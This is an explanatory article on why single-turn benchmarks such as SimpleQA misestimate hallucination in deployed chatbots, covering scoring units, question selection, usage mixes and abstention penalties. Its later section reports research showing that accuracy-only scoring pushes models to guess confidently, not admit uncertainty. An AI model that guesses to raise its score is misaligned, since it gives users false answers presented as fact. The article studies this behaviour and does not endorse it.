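# Why single-turn question-answering benchmarks give misleading estimates of hallucination in deployed applications

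## What a single-turn hallucination benchmark measures

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a language model that is false or unsupported by the model's sources. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next, and likely sentences can be false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot, when asked for the title of co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation, confidently gave three different titles, all wrong.

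Developers and researchers track hallucination with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. The best-known hallucination benchmarks are single-turn, meaning each item is one prompt and one answer, with no earlier conversation. They are usually closed-book as well, so the model answers from what it learned in training, without search or supplied documents. The result is a percentage of wrong answers. How well that percentage estimates the rate at which a product built on the model will make things up depends on what the testers counted, which questions they asked and what software they ran around the model.

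### Two senses of the word

The definition above combines two ideas with separate histories. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "hallucination" to machine translation, where researchers first used it for output that was disconnected from the source text. The word came to cover false statements in general once models began answering questions without a source text.

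Liu and colleagues give an invented example of each sense. In the first, a model asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature names Haruki Murakami. The winner was Jon Fosse, so the answer is false about the world. In the second, a model summarizes a news article reporting that a company called TechCorp had revenue of $2.1 billion, short of the $2.3 billion that analysts expected. The summary says TechCorp beat expectations, a mistake that a reader can catch from the article alone. The summary lacks grounding, the usual term for support in a source that the model was given, retrieved or cited.

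A sentence can be a hallucination in one of these senses but not the other. Suppose a prompt includes a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general questions might call it correct. To resolve this, Liu and colleagues propose that every test specify what counts as the truth, what the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict.

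*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination more narrowly, as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input, and uses "factuality" for correctness about the world. Under this definition, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is out of date, not hallucinating, if it still names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris games. The distinction helps developers identify what to repair. But the user gets a wrong answer in either case, so the broader definition is more useful for estimating how often that happens.

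### SimpleQA, from question to score

TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), an influential early benchmark, tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. Bang and colleagues found that it had leaked into training data and that some of its reference answers were wrong. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024, is the clearest example of the single-turn format. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) explains how it was built.

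OpenAI's contractors wrote short questions with a single indisputable answer that would not change over time, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). For example, a question had to ask which city two people met in, rather than where they met, because "where" could be answered with either a city or a law firm. The contractors also favoured questions that OpenAI's models got wrong, which greatly affects the score. A second contractor then answered each question without seeing the first contractor's answer, and OpenAI kept only the questions on which the two agreed, leaving 4,326. When a third contractor answered a random 1,000 of these, the disagreements pointed to real faults in about 3% of the questions.

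An evaluator sends the model one question at a time and passes each reply to a grader, here a second language model with written instructions. The grader sees the question, the reference answer and the reply, and chooses one of three labels. Wei and colleagues illustrate the labels with a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup (the answer is Wout Weghorst).

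| Label | Rule | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Contains the full reference answer and nothing that contradicts it | Weghorst, with the minutes of his goals |
| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge | Weghorst, and perhaps van Dijk too |
| Not attempted | Leaves out the full answer but does not contradict it | "I don't know" |

SimpleQA uses the label "not attempted" for replies that decline to answer, but the label also covers some partial answers. The grader's instructions, printed in full in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, include a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. A reply that names Malia and expresses uncertainty about the other child counts as not attempted, while "Malia" alone counts as incorrect. The grader works only from the reference answer, so it has little basis for checking anything else a reply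 adds. Within those limits it seems accurate. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with two of the grades.

On SimpleQA, GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong, and left 1.0% unattempted. OpenAI has since used the share of all questions answered wrongly as a hallucination rate, although other testers use a different denominator. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for a later model family, gives gpt-5-thinking a hallucination rate of 40% on SimpleQA without web access, with 55% of answers correct.

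The next generation of models still gave wrong answers to many questions on this test. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, ran all 4,326 questions on four leading models of late 2025. Their scores imply wrong answers to about 28% of the questions for Gemini 3 Pro, 30% for Claude Opus 4.5, 44% for GPT-5 and 47% for Grok 4. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the set to 1,000 questions, removing duplicates and bad labels and balancing the topics, but kept the format of short questions with short answers.

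### Wrong claims and wrong answers

A SimpleQA reply usually contains one fact that matters, so counting wrong facts gives the same result as counting wrong replies. Replies in most products are longer, so an evaluator has to choose whether to count errors by claim or by reply. The claim-level rate is the share of factual claims that are wrong or unsupported. The response-level rate is the share of replies that contain at least one such claim.

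If 100 answers contain ten claims each and 20 of the 1,000 claims are false, the claim-level rate is 2%. The response-level rate, which is the share of answers with at least one false claim, is 20% if the false claims fall in 20 different answers and 2% if they all fall in two. When each claim has the same chance p of being false, independently of the others, an answer with k claims contains at least one false claim with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. This probability rises quickly as answers get longer.

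Real systems show the same gap. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) evaluates eight retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, in which a language model answers questions using retrieved legal texts. One system, built on GPT-5, answered 149 questions about the EU's data protection law, averaging 17.9 claims per answer. Only 1.5% of its claims lacked support, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one unsupported claim. The formula would predict about 24%, but the real figure is somewhat lower because errors cluster and answers vary in length.

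The choice of unit can also change how two systems compare. A system that used the same retrieval method with the older Mixtral model had a claim-level rate of 3.4%, more than twice that of the GPT-5 system. Its answers were shorter, at about ten claims each, and its response-level rate was also 20.1%. A lawyer who discards any memo containing an error would rate the two systems equal, but one who checks every claim separately would prefer the GPT-5 system.

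### What a deployer wants to know

A deployer (the company or team that puts a model into a product) needs to know the deployed rate, which is how often its application hallucinates on its own users' inputs and with its own serving stack. The serving stack is everything between the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the user. It includes the numerical precision, inference software, sampling settings, prompt template, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), routing between models, tools and filters.

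Both rates are averages. Let g(q, T) be the probability that the model's reply to question q, under the tester's settings T, earns the label "incorrect" from the benchmark's grader. It is a probability because the same model can answer the same question differently on different tries. For a benchmark of n questions, the benchmark rate is

B = (1/n) × [g(q₁, T) + g(q₂, T) + … + g(qₙ, T)]

Now let x₁, x₂ and so on be the inputs that reach the application, each including any earlier conversation, and let w₁, w₂ and so on be their shares of the traffic, adding up to 1. Let h(x, S) be the probability that the reply to x, under the application's serving stack S, contains a hallucination by the standard the deployer cares about. The deployed rate is

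D = w₁ × h(x₁, S) + w₂ × h(x₂, S) + …

This is a response-level rate; a deployer who prefers a claim-level rate would count claims in the same way. The two formulas need to share only the model, so B and D can differ in the inputs (q versus x, and the weight given to each one), the system (T versus S) and the measurement (g versus h).

A benchmark's hallucination rate can differ from an application's solely because the questions differ. A model that falsely answers 40% of obscure trivia questions and 2% of routine ones would have a 40% hallucination rate on a benchmark made up entirely of obscure trivia. In an application where 5% of the questions are obscure trivia and the rest are routine, the same model, with the same settings and grader, would have a rate of 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.9%.

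Changing the system changes the hallucination rate even when the questions stay the same. With web search, a model can look up the Rosenblatt Award, but it can also copy a mistake from a bad page. The scoring standard also affects the rate. Das and colleagues scored the same answers by two standards, and the response-level rate of their GPT-5 system on data protection law fell from 20.1% to 10.7% when they counted only claims that the evidence contradicted, not those it merely failed to support. These effects can work in opposite directions, so B may be higher or lower than D, and a close match may be luck.

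OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 show how much benchmark results can differ from results on realistic prompts. On SimpleQA without web access, gpt-5-thinking had a hallucination rate of 40% and its predecessor o3 had 46%. OpenAI also tested both models with browsing on, using prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and found at least one major factual error in 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses and 22.0% of o3's. The models' rates were close on SimpleQA but differed by more than a factor of four on the representative prompts. The inputs, the system and the measurement all differed between the two tests, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The rates on the representative prompts are also estimates, produced by a model grader that agreed with human reviewers on 75% of the claims they both judged.

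*New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. An estimate for the wider universe needs a larger margin of error, because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. Even that estimate covers only questions similar to the benchmark's, and an application's users may ask very different ones.

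### Validity

In educational and psychological testing, validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) stresses that validity depends on the claim as well as on the test. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured. The paper's example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is decent evidence that the system can also do textbook linear algebra, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert.

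The same goes for gpt-5-thinking's 40% error rate on SimpleQA. It follows almost directly that the model would get about 40% wrong again if it repeated the test. The results also support, fairly well, the modest further conclusion that the model tends to guess when it lacks an obscure fact and cannot look it up, since it got 40% of the questions wrong and left only about 5% unattempted. But whether 40% of a travel company's chatbot replies will contain a falsehood depends on the customers' questions, the company's search tools and what the company counts as a falsehood, and SimpleQA provides no information about any of these.

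Wei and colleagues, who created SimpleQA, wrote that it measures factuality only for short queries with a single verifiable answer, and that they did not know whether skill at short answers correlates with skill at long answers containing many facts. Later work gives some reason to doubt that it does. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 small open models for the same facts one at a time and five at a time, and almost all were less accurate when the questions came together.

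Few benchmark designers collect the evidence that would settle such questions. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds from leading conferences up to 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 53% of the articles offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 31% compared their results with a more realistic setting.

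## How benchmark questions differ from what people ask

In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI tested four models on both SimpleQA without web access and realistic ChatGPT prompts with browsing. For the ChatGPT prompts, it also published a claim-level error rate, which counts both minor and major errors. If SimpleQA scores predicted everyday error rates, the two columns of results below would rise and fall together.

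| Model | Wrong answers on SimpleQA, no web (share of questions) | Wrong claims on ChatGPT prompts, browsing on (share of claims) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 40% | 4.5% | 8.9 |
| o3 | 46% | 12.7% | 3.6 |
| gpt-5-main | 47% | 9.6% | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 12.9% | 4.0 |

The models gpt-5-thinking and o3 reason at length before they reply, while gpt-5-main and GPT-4o reply faster. GPT-4o's 52% is lower than its 60.8% from 2024, probably because OpenAI tested a later version.

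The ratios range from 3.6 to 8.9, so no single factor converts one rate to the other. A developer who had seen only GPT-4o's results might have guessed that the claim-level rate is about a quarter of the SimpleQA rate. For gpt-5-thinking, that would give 10%, more than twice the rate OpenAI found.

The order of the models changes too. On SimpleQA, o3 is one point better than gpt-5-main, a gap small enough to be chance on a test of 4,326 questions. On the ChatGPT prompts, o3 makes about a third more errors per claim than gpt-5-main. The improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking also looks much larger on the ChatGPT prompts, where the error rate falls by 65%, compared with 13% on SimpleQA.

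The questions, the system and the measurement all differ here too. For the second column, a grader used web search to find errors and counted them by claim. A reply from gpt-5-thinking to a ChatGPT prompt contained 7.2 correct claims on average, and many of those were probably facts that almost any model gets right. SimpleQA grades only one hard fact per question. Declining to answer also lowers a model's SimpleQA rate.

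Browsing cannot be the whole explanation. OpenAI also tested the models without browsing on two public sets of open-ended prompts: LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about particular things or broad concepts, and FActScore, which asks for biographies. On these prompts, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. So even without browsing, the gap between the two models was small on SimpleQA and large on open-ended prompts.

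All four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. The table is still useful for comparing two ways of measuring, but its percentages do not describe current products.

### Why SimpleQA's questions are hard

SimpleQA's questions are difficult by design. A contractor who wrote a question had to read four replies to it from OpenAI models, and if all four were correct, the contractor had to write a different question. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, all four replies came from versions of GPT-4 for most of the project. Towards the end, OpenAI replaced one of the GPT-4 models with the weaker GPT-3.5 to make the questions slightly easier and get some signal on smaller models. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) says most questions "had to induce hallucinations".

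Choosing questions this way raises the error rate even if the model stays the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that contractors draft 1,000 questions. A model gets 900 of them wrong 1% of the time and the other 100 wrong 60% of the time, so its error rate on the whole set is 6.9%. The contractors now run the model four times on each question and keep only the questions with at least one wrong answer. A question that the model gets wrong with probability p survives with probability

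1 − (1 − p)⁴

which is about 4% for an easy question and 97% for a hard one. About 35 easy questions and 97 hard ones remain. When the model answers those again, its error rate is about 44%.

This calculation treats the four tries as independent, but replies from related models are not. It also doesn't account for contractors finding a type of question that GPT-4 gets wrong and writing many more like it, as some seem to have done. Haas and colleagues found that 119 questions in SimpleQA, 2.7% of the whole set, ask when various Colombian municipalities were founded. They suspect that the contractors' incentives led to this repetition.

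Although the test was built from GPT-4's mistakes, its questions are hard in general, not just for OpenAI's models. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* checks this by also testing Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o.

Each question had to be answerable by the end of 2023 and have a single, unchanging answer supported by at least two different websites. A third of the answers are dates, about a quarter are people and 15% are numbers. One question asks for the day, month and year in which Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* was certified Gold. Another asks for the name of the woman whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

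SimpleQA's rules for questions make grading reliable, but they exclude this week's news, requests for advice, vague questions and anything about a document the user has pasted in. Some of these requests are much easier than SimpleQA's questions and some are harder, so the hallucination rate on the benchmark can be higher or lower than the rate in deployment. For the longer conversations in the HalluHard benchmark, for example, SimpleQA's rate appears to be too low.

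A benchmark that starts from users' real interests still differs from what people ask if its designers then filter for difficulty. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a closed-book test that began with questions reflecting the interests of many users. Popular topics tended to be easy, so the designers chose the least frequent topics in the pool. They then tested five open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) and kept only the questions that all five got wrong. The remaining 2,104 questions look like things people type into a search box, such as "kevin abstract hometown" or the boiling point of triphosgene. GPT-5 got 55.7% of them right.

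The filter removed questions that models usually get right, but a deployed hallucination rate has to include those questions. The designers had a good reason for filtering, since a test that every model passes can't be used to rank models. They also made the ranking fairer by filtering with models they didn't plan to rank.

### Label errors and SimpleQA Verified

Some of SimpleQA's reference answers are unreliable. When a third contractor answered 1,000 of the questions, 56 answers didn't match the reference answers. OpenAI's researchers read all 56 and attributed 15 mismatches to the grader, 13 to the contractor and 28 to the question. Some of the faulty questions were ambiguous, such as one about the distance between two cities that didn't specify driving or flying. For others, reputable websites gave conflicting answers, such as different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval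 Reserve. A few questions had two right answers. For instance, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

Even at this low rate, faulty questions could account for more than half of the apparent errors of a model that gets 5% of the questions wrong, though they hardly matter for a model that gets 40% wrong.

Haas and colleagues tried to repair the set. They first allowed only one question per source page, which cut the 4,326 questions to 3,095. Removing near-duplicates left 2,664. They then dropped questions whose sources restricted AI companies' web crawlers, leaving 1,855, and balanced the topics and answer types, leaving 1,218. Finally, they checked the answers against several sources, corrected some, and discarded questions whose sources conflicted, leaving 1,073. For many numerical questions, they also replaced the exact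 answer with an acceptable range.

Removing the bad questions had made the test easier, so Haas and colleagues made it harder again by removing 73 questions that all the leading models they used as a filter had answered correctly. This selection lowered the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 58.4 to 55.6, although the model had not changed. The score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted questions, but this model attempted almost every question, so its score is close to the percentage it answered correctly. A score of 58.4% on 1,073 questions is about 627 correct answers. Taking away 73 leaves 554 out of 1,000, or 55.4%, which is close to the published 55.6.

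On average, models scored almost the same on SimpleQA Verified as on SimpleQA, because the effects of the cleaning and the extra difficulty roughly cancelled out. But GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.4, and OpenAI's o4-mini gained 2.9. All three changes were statistically significant, even though both versions use short factual questions from the same original pool. SimpleQA Verified is a better test of factual recall, but its questions are no closer to a random sample of what users ask.

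### What people use chatbots for

The best public data on ordinary use come from OpenAI. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. To protect privacy, a language model sorted the messages by topic and no researcher read them. By mid-2025, each topic's share of messages was roughly as follows.

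| Topic | Share of messages | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | Tutoring, how-to advice, health and fitness, brainstorming |
| Seeking information | 24% | People, current events, products, recipes |
| Writing | 24% | Editing, emails, translation, summaries, fiction |
| Multimedia | 7% | Making and analyzing images |
| Technical help | 5% | Programming, calculation, data analysis |
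| Everything else | about 11% | Small talk, personal matters, unclear messages |

SimpleQA's questions fall under the topic "seeking information", which also covers shopping, cooking and the news. Fewer than 24% of messages can therefore resemble a SimpleQA question, and the share about facts as obscure as Comrie's marriage is surely much smaller.

In about two-thirds of the writing requests, users ask ChatGPT to edit, translate, summarize or otherwise work on text they supply. This requires little recall of facts, but the model can still hallucinate by adding a detail that the text doesn't support. SimpleQA has no items that could reveal such a mistake.

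Real messages also depend on what came before, whereas a SimpleQA question has to make sense alone. Chatterji and colleagues give an invented example in which a user asks for three cultural activities to do with teenagers and then writes only "10 more". Their classifier needed the earlier messages to interpret requests like this, and a model needs them to reply.

The mix of requests changes quickly. In the year to July 2025, writing fell from 36% of messages to 24% and seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that multimedia reached 7.8% after the release of a new image generator in April 2026, though practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the largest categories. These figures describe individual accounts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which runs to September 2026, leaves out enterprise accounts and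 the coding product Codex, and OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical uses. A company building a tool for its own accountants would learn little from this data about what those accountants will ask.

People in different places also ask for different things. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for *How People Use ChatGPT*, a separate study with the same title. The mix of topics was much like OpenAI's worldwide figures when the conversations were sorted into OpenAI's broad categories, but finer categories showed clear local differences. The largest group of conversations in Brazil was about health and wellness (9.2%), and in Pakistan it was translation between Urdu and English (7.2%). Current affairs came second in Nigeria (7.0%). SimpleQA excludes most questions of that kind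 because it only allows questions whose answers don't change. The participants were paid online workers who agreed to share their history, so they don't represent their countries as a whole.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also read 400 conversations in which users shared feelings or personal circumstances. Nearly all contained a request as well, and the personal details were part of it. One user, for example, listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does. A model can recall every fact about the drug correctly and still answer this user wrongly by misjudging how those facts apply to the symptoms.

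How researchers collect conversations also affects which uses appear common. According to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), practical guidance made up 14.7% of Australian conversations, about half its worldwide share of 28.8%, and writing made up 33.2%. But the Australian conversations come from WildChat, a public collection from a third-party chatbot whose users agreed to share their chats, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that these users tend to be more technical. The gap in practical guidance may therefore reflect who uses that chatbot as much as how Australians use ChatGPT.

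Products differ from one another even more. *ShareChat* (2025) compares conversations from several chatbots and reports that seeking information accounted for 63.3% of requests on Perplexity, an AI search service, and 34.2% on ChatGPT. Claude had the highest share of requests for technical help, at 17.0%. The 34.2% for ChatGPT is ten points above the figure from OpenAI's own sample, which is another reason to treat any published mix of requests as a rough guide. A deployer whose product is already running can get a better estimate from its own logs.

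### Hallucinations in real conversations

A deployer needs to know both what people ask and how often the model goes wrong on each kind of request. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) reports these error rates, measured by hand, for its dataset AuthenHallu, which consists of real conversations between people and chatbots.

Ren and colleagues began with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations from April to August 2023. They kept safe English conversations with exactly two user messages and two replies, and dropped those with very short or very long messages, which left about 48,000. A program then grouped these by the similarity of their opening messages. The researchers discarded groups made up mainly of stories or computer code, nearly half of the remaining conversations, because it is hard to say objectively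 whether a story contains a hallucination. From the other 24 groups they took the 400 conversations nearest the groups' centers, with more from the larger groups.

Three annotators with computing backgrounds independently labelled the first 200 conversations, and the lead annotator settled disagreements. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.591 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). One annotator then labelled the other 200 alone. If trained people disagree this often about whether a reply contains a hallucination, any measured rate depends partly on who did the labelling.

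Of the 800 replies, 251 contained a hallucination, or 31.4%. The rate varied widely by topic.

| Topic of the opening message | Replies with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Math and number problems | 60% |
| Dates, time and calendar | 60% |
| Medical and health information | 36% |
| Languages and translation | 33% |
| Geography and world affairs | 32% |
| Finance and investment | 28% |
| Life advice | 20% |
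| Professional emails and business writing | 17% |
| Casual conversation and greetings | 14% |
| Humor and jokes | 0% |

The percentages for single topics are rough. With 800 replies spread over 24 topics, the average topic has about 33 replies, and a measured rate of 33% on that many has a margin of error of about 16 points. The difference between math and business emails is probably real, but translation and geography are too close to distinguish from chance.

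Ren and colleagues define hallucination broadly, including any reply that conflicts with the user's message or the earlier conversation. When one user asked how to make amphetamines and got a general description of the drug, the annotators counted the reply as a hallucination because it did not answer the question, though many people would call it evasive. Of the 251 hallucinations, 94 conflicted with the user's message or the conversation rather than with facts about the world. A test like SimpleQA would miss nearly all errors of this kind.

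The 31.4% figure is a poor guide to the hallucination rate of any product in use today. Nearly half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023, and only 1.25% were with GPT-4. Models have since become far better at mathematics, so even the order of the topics may have changed. Choosing conversations near the center of each group also favors typical requests over odd ones, and models may well fail most on the odd ones. AuthenHallu is still good evidence that the hallucination rate in real use depends heavily on the subject. Two products built on the same models could have very different rates if one helped with homework and the other polished emails.

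### Reweighting by a product's own traffic

A deployer with both halves can apply the formula for the deployed rate to kinds of request instead of single inputs. Survey researchers make a similar adjustment when a sample overrepresents one group.

A hypothetical office assistant handles three kinds of request: drafting text from the user's notes, looking things up with a search tool, and sometimes answering questions about obscure facts from memory. The table shows the result for two offices that use the same assistant.

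| Kind of request | Error rate | Share in office A | Adds to A's rate | Share in office B | Adds to B's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 2% | 80% | 1.6 points | 65% | 1.3 points |
| Lookups with search | 6% | 15% | 0.9 points | 15% | 0.9 points |
| Obscure facts | 40% | 5% | 2.0 points | 20% | 8.0 points |
| **All requests** | | 100% | **4.5%** | 100% | **10.2%** |

Office B's rate is more than double office A's because 15 percentage points of traffic have moved from drafting to obscure facts. The model and its error rate on each kind of request are the same. Each point that moves adds 0.38 points to the overall rate, because the error rate is 38 points higher on obscure questions than on drafting requests. Even in office A, where obscure questions are only one request in twenty, they cause 44% of the errors. The deployer therefore needs an accurate count of obscure questions,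 which is difficult to get when they are rare.

The mix of requests can also decide which model is better. Suppose a rival model gets only 25% of obscure questions wrong but makes errors in 4% of drafts, and is equally good at lookups. On a benchmark of obscure facts, its error rate is much lower, at 25% against 40%. Its overall error rate is higher in office A, at 5.35% against 4.5%, but lower in office B, at 8.5% against 10.2%. If lookups stay at 15%, the two models tie when obscure facts make up 10% of requests.

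In tests by Cheng and colleagues, Grok 4 answered 58.6% of the closed-book questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 30.6%. When the task was to write a long answer from a supplied document, Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher, by 62.1% to 54.7%. An office that mainly summarizes reports would choose the wrong model if it looked only at the closed-book scores.

Reweighting works only if the error rate for each kind of request is about the same in the product as in the benchmark. If the 40% for obscure facts comes from a benchmark whose designers kept the questions that models got wrong, users' own obscure questions would probably produce fewer errors. Narrower categories help, but each has fewer examples, and AuthenHallu's wide margins of error show how quickly the estimates become unreliable.

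The method also needs an error rate for every kind of request, and SimpleQA can supply at most the rate for obscure facts. If the deployer of office A's assistant knew only that 40% figure, they could calculate that obscure questions add 2 points to the overall rate. The error rate on the other 95% of requests could be from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 2% to 97%.

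## How grading and abstention change the reported rate

Even for a single kind of request, the error rate depends on how the evaluator treats abstentions, which are replies such as "I don't know" that give no answer. Suppose a model answers a share c of the questions correctly, gets a share i wrong and leaves a share a unanswered, so that c + i + a = 1. Evaluators call three different fractions the "hallucination rate".

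| Rate | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong per question | i / (c + i + a) | How often a question leads to a wrong answer |
| Wrong per attempt | i / (c + i) | How often an answer is wrong, once the model gives one |
| Wrong per miss | i / (i + a) | How often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one |

A miss is any question that the model answers wrongly or declines to answer. The three rates can differ widely, as OpenAI's SimpleQA results for three models show.

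| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Wrong per question | Wrong per attempt | Wrong per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 5% | 40% | 42% | 89% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 52% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 1% | 75% | 76% | 99% |

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives only accuracy and a "hallucination rate", without stating the denominator of that rate. The denominator appears to be all questions, because Kalai and colleagues later ran the two mini models and found similar shares of wrong answers among all questions.

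The small model gpt-5-thinking-mini has a lower error rate than the full gpt-5-thinking per question (26% against 40%) and per question not answered correctly (33% against 89%), but a higher one per attempted answer (54% against 42%). It answers fewer than half as many questions correctly. It makes fewer false statements because it declines about half the questions, but more than half of the answers it does give are wrong. A user who can check answers elsewhere might prefer the full model, while one who accepts them unchecked might be safer with the small one.

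The per-miss rate is the easiest to misread. A model that never declines has a per-miss rate of 100%, even if it gets 99% of the questions right. The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 40, for a per-miss rate of 20% (10 of 50). Its successor correctly answers 30 of the 40 questions the first model declined and is otherwise the same. Its per-miss rate is 50% (10 of 20), although it gives the same number of wrong answers.

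The per-question rate is the per-miss rate multiplied by the share of questions that the model did not answer correctly. For gpt-5-thinking, that is 89% × 45%, or 40%.

### Why models guess

The differences between these models come largely from how readily they guess. In a September 2025 OpenAI preprint and a revised version published in *Nature* in April 2026, Kalai and colleagues trace guessing to two stages of a model's development.

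The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces errors even if every sentence in the text is true. Their proof uses the model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability and false otherwise. They show that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the classifier's error rate. A classifier can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so it can do little with a birthday that the training text doesn't mention.

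In a simplified setting, a model's share of false answers is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthday questions wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The result assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training text. Pretraining tends to produce this match, but later training can undo it, so the proof does not show that hallucination is unavoidable in a finished product.

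In the second stage, developers use benchmark scores to guide further improvements to the model. Most benchmarks report accuracy, which gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, compared with zero for "I don't know". Developers who choose training data and methods by accuracy will tend to choose the ones that make the model guess.

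Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards to find out how common this kind of scoring is. Only WildBench, which uses real user chats, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and even it may score such replies lower than ones with hallucinations. On its 10-point scale, a reply that doesn't help the user should get 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some hallucinations should get 5 or 6.

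When Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini (the name developers use for gpt-5-thinking-mini) got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. o4-mini ranks higher by accuracy, even though it gave more than three and a half times as many wrong answers.

### When a model should answer

Taking points off for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

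p − (1 − p) × L

If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses L points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining, which scores zero, when the probability of a correct answer, p, is greater than L / (1 + L). If t is this threshold, then L = t / (1 − t), so an evaluator who wants answers only when the model's confidence is above 75% should deduct 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points for each error.

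| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

An evaluator can create the same incentive without deductions by giving t points for an abstention and nothing for an error. Answering then earns p on average and abstaining earns t, so the model should answer when p exceeds t. The idea of penalizing errors long predates chatbots, and Kalai and colleagues cite a 1970 paper on pattern recognition by C. K. Chow.

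A penalty can also be used to choose between gpt-5-thinking and its mini version. Based on the system card's figures, gpt-5-thinking scores 0.55 − 0.40L per question and the mini version scores 0.22 − 0.26L. The mini version scores higher only if L, the penalty for an error, is above about 2.4 points. At that penalty, both scores are well below zero, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would beat both models. At any penalty low enough for either model to be worth using on these questions, the full model scores higher, despite its higher per-question error rate. This comparison assumes that neither model changes its behavior when the penalty changes.

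### Open-rubric evaluation

Evaluators have usually applied penalties without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" evaluations, in which evaluators state in the prompt how they will score errors and abstentions. They might explain that a wrong answer loses a point, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. On a test scored by accuracy, they would instead tell the model to make its best guess. Students usually know how an exam is scored, and they guess more in exams than in everyday life.

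Kalai and colleagues tested the idea by running SimpleQA on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to find out which kinds of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method of reducing hallucination. The model answers each question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer; if not, the user gets "I don't know".

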